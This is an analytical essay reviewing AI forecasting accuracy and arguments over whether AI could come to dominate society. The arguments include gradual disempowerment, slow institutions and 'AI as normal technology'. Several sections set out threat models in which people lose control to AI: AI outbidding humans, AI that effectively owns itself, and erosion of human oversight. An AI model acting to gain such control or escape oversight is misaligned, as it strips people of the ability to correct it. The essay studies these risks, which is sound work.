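Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks more plausible than its critics expected. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date of 2061, 32 years later than his. Hassabis now forecasts the same year as Kurzweil, and the AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier one. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 relies on brains merging with machines, and brain implants have improved much more slowly than AI has.

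### Recent forecasts were too late

Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's measured abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made in the previous 18 months, including his own. Many came from a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and government policy, which Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

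| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
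| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster's error was even larger. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections and wars, where the safest guess is often that little will change. The habit of guessing this way makes their forecasts worse when a quantity doubles every few months.

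Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Going from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, and the same doubling would take a model from 10% to about 18%, not 12%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If researchers thought the event equally likely in each year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance that it would happen that soon. Tetlock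 and Karger's panel did better in 2025, when it gave a median chance of 60% by 2040, though its forecast also counted AI that only gave substantial help. A quarter of the panel said 30% or less. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

One underlying acceleration would push all the test scores past their forecasts together, so these misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

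*AI 2027*, the most aggressive published scenario, had a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, more than the $38 billion the scenario projected for the leading AI company by September 2026.

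### What a poor record implies

Simon's failed forecasts, which people often cite to dismiss predictions of AI in the next few years, are weaker evidence than they seem, because anything that happens after a long wait will have been predicted too early several times. A forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years would have been wrong in 1958, 1968 and 1978, but right in 1988. The earlier failures were little help in judging the 1988 forecast, because by then programs were playing at master level and improving every year.

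A better version of the objection is that forecasters put human-level AI about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding by Armstrong and Sotala, based on limited data, that predictions tend to fall 15 to 25 years ahead. The surveys since 2012 don't fit that pattern well. Human-level AI was forecast to be 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in the 2022 survey and 24 in the 2023 survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose definition is easier to meet, the forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to seven in early 2026. These forecasts have not stayed a fixed distance ahead, although that doesn't make them correct.

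There is no simple way to correct such forecasts. Adding 20 years would have improved the famous forecasts of the 1960s and made nearly all the recent benchmark forecasts worse. The forecasts were also about different things, since Simon predicted that machines would do all work and the recent forecasters predicted scores on particular tests. A forecaster could expect test scores to rise later than they do and still expect machines to take over work too soon, for example by assuming that AI will replace mathematicians once it scores 94% on FrontierMath.

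The record of past forecasts is a reason to be less confident. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's November report implied. The project responded by moving its dates earlier, which is reasonable if METR is right. But a model that assigned such a low probability to a result implied by a report three months later probably has too narrow a range, and a wider range should include later dates as well as earlier ones. The project's forecast at least has a definition that a company could check and a deadline at the end of 2027.

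## Evidence on whether faster improvement leads to dominance

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, like nearly all the others, is about what AI will be able to do rather than whether it will dominate. Faster improvement would lead to dominance only if people and organizations handed over work and decisions to AI and were then unable or unwilling to take them back. Test scores and time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether either would happen.

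### Decisions that stay slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the scientific and technological change between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

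People don't learn faster when technology advances faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If people's thinking had sped up too, the same events would just have happened sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a normal century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A president would face 40 years' worth of new technology in a four-year term. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly, but people would still need time to take in the advice, and institutions would still need time to act on it.

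This is a good argument that people would make worse decisions, but it doesn't show that AI would make the decisions instead. A government with 20 minutes to respond might leave the choice to a machine, but it might also blunder, or a few officials might act without consulting anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the people who control superintelligence could take over, in which case most of humanity would lose control to other people rather than to AI.

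Institutions might also speed up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) agree that governments may not keep pace if AI accelerates AI research, and that workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. But they add that rapid progress could push governments to reform, and that better forecasts from AI could help people adapt. Nobody knows how far institutions can accelerate, because none has had to work at ten times its usual pace for long.

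### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could become dominant even if it improved without sudden jumps and never tried to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People influence both deliberately, by voting and shopping. They also have a less visible influence, because a state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers has to give its citizens some reason to cooperate. This is true to some extent even of dictatorships.

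AI could remove the need for human workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has been about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. Consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If companies use AI instead, less money reaches workers, and what people want has less effect on what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then find it harder to protect their incomes through politics.

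People could refuse to hand over the work, but a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would leave fewer people able to do the work if AI turned out to be worse at it than expected.

They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear when those communities failed, which limited the damage. If AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers, that limit would no longer apply.

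Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Rising living standards can hide relative disempowerment. Suppose the whole economy grows by 20% a year and people's income by 5%. After ten years people are 63% richer, but if they started with 60% of all income, they now have 16%.

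Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of companies, who are people. Their wealth would not make AI dominant unless they also let AI decide what to do with it. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because AI could work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the claim that workers will lose income.

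No state has stopped needing its people, so there is also little direct evidence about what happens when one does. The closest cases are countries that rely on oil revenue. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even these countries need people to run the oil industry and serve in the army.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. A gradual loss gives people time to notice and object. If rising unemployment led voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted, the process might stop early. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so people might not manage to coordinate in time.

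### Power, tools and adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that greater intelligence would give AI control over people. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have gained it mainly by using tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They expect people to stay in control of advanced AI and to spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

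The experiments on human–AI teams count against part of this view. On many fixed tasks, AI alone did better than people who could consult it, so it was more capable than they were in at least one useful sense. But these results don't refute the claim about power, because doing a task better does not by itself transfer authority over it. A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than an AI still has the authority to choose the patient's treatment under the law and the hospital's rules.

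Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products, which organizations then have to adopt. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. One company trains a better language model, another uses it to build a legal research tool, and somebody then has to persuade law firms to use the tool widely. Self-improving AI would directly speed up the first step, but might do little to persuade the law firms.

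In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI itself. An AI doesn't gain a medical licence or access to a company's bank account by redesigning itself. They also think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast what AI would be like by 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, which he has acknowledged. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, and it should make people cautious about predicting slow social effects as well as fast ones.

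By November 2026 the argument had shifted further from AI's abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They criticize what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to transforming society. They also criticize people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

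Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. They accept the reply but ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. This is sensible, but it makes their forecast of slow effects less secure, because if they succeed in speeding up institutions, AI's effects will arrive sooner.

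### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides think institutions change slowly, but one side therefore expects AI's effects to be slow, while the other sees the slowness as a source of danger. Which side is right depends largely on whether an effect of AI has to wait for an institution to act. A regulator must approve a new drug before it goes on sale, so a slow regulator delays the effect. A hacker with a new kind of cyberattack needs nobody's approval, so a slow government delays only the response. Neither side's examples settle the question for ordinary business decisions. A bank may be free to let an AI choose its investments today but need permission to let one approve mortgages.

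Narayanan and Kapoor respond to warnings about fast progress mainly by arguing that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape what it does. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that people need influence to use those chances, and may be losing it. For example, a law that requires human review is a limit outside the AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, but a wealthy AI industry could lobby to repeal it. This disagreement is also about relative speed, because it depends on whether people tighten the rules faster than competition weakens them.

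The comparison with earlier technologies is also disputed. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes the worry that, although people could work with their brains when machines replaced their muscles, it is unclear what they would do once machines took over the brain work. Narayanan (2026) replies in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he expects AI to amplify people's abilities more than replace them, and that future jobs will be radically different from today's.

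Narayanan thinks the comparison with normal technology holds unless there is some break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, given METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But he doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues think AI can't yet do open-ended research on AI, because expert reviewers in their tests firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. However, one round of failures is little evidence of how quickly the agents are improving.

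*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, in which case no jobs are left. The essay describes getting there by paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. This is a good challenge to anyone who names a task that AI will supposedly never do, but it applies better to jobs than to dominance. AI could become able to do every job while people still owned the companies and wrote the laws, and it could gain a great deal of control over finance or government while still being unable to do some jobs, such as roof repair.

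### Effects on work so far

Data on pay show smaller effects than AI's test scores might suggest. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots seemed especially useful. It found that using chatbots had changed earnings and hours by less than 1%.

That is good evidence that early chatbots did not quickly transform these jobs, but the data end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Pay and hours are also slow to change. A worker who finishes a report in half the time may spend the rest of the workday on something else, and the employer is unlikely to renegotiate the contract because of it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect on pay than against a large effect on how much people got done.

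AI has spread quickly in programming. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day. They also cite a report from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. Such quick adoption counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades, at least for software. But the figures don't show how much more work gets done, and Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how directly better test scores raise productivity.

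National productivity figures measure output directly and include new companies and products that AI makes possible, but an average over a whole economy can hide a sizeable effect in one part of it. If AI raised output per hour by 20% in jobs that make up a twentieth of the economy, the national figure would rise by only about 1%, which a bad year for construction or retail could cancel. Any change is also hard to attribute to AI, because nobody can observe what productivity would have been without it.

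If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' share of income will fall. In the United States that share has been drifting down since about 2000, long before language models, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

### Why slow effects fit both views

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted small effects, but their opponents didn't predict large ones by 2026 either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technological progress to accelerate once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, which it doesn't yet. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their influence as long as others need their work.

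Rising wages would not settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The human share of spending follows much the same path in Coey's model.

Early adoption is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The table shows two hypothetical countries where AI does 1% of all paid work at the start. The share doubles every year in one country and rises by two percentage points a year in the other.

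| Year | Share doubles every year | Share rises two points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 16% | 9% |
| 5 | 32% | 11% |
| 6 | 64% | 13% |

In this example, the country heading for rapid automation is slightly behind for the first two years, and in the third year an ordinary survey could barely detect a difference between the two countries. By the sixth year, their levels of automation are very different. Real adoption wouldn't double so regularly, and it could level off at any point in either country. But a few years of modest figures can't show which path an economy is on.

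### Data that would separate them

Better tests would measure who makes decisions as well as how much work AI does. Chan and colleagues propose several measures for AI companies, where handing over research would matter most. These include the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing power, and how often AI is used in high-stakes decisions. They also want companies to track the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Similar measures could be useful in banks, hospitals and government departments.

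| Measure | If human organizations set the pace | If people are losing influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from a new ability to its wide use | Stays at many years, even as AI improves faster | Shrinks as AI improves |
| Share of income that goes to workers | Fairly stable, as people move to new tasks | Falls for years, even while the economy grows quickly |
| High-stakes decisions | People review them and often change them | AI makes more of them, and people rarely change the result |
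| Companies that keep strict human oversight | Hold their market share | Lose business to companies that don't |

No row would be decisive on its own. For example, workers' share of income could fall because a few people had become extremely rich, and reviewers might rarely change an AI's decisions because the decisions were good. The fourth row is the most direct test of Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competition will force people to give up control. That test requires comparing companies that are similar apart from their oversight, which may be hard to find, and the difference might take years to show in their sales. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such data private, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting.

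Some forecasts will be easier to check. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in November. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 is more than 50% likely, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

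These predictions are about ability, so they can't by themselves show whether AI will dominate. But if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, the years after it will test Narayanan and Kapoor's view much more severely than anything has so far. AI would be better than every expert, and people could see whether hospitals, courts and companies still decided for themselves when and how to use it. If progress stalls, workers may keep their influence only because AI can't replace them, and the effect of much more capable AI will remain untested.
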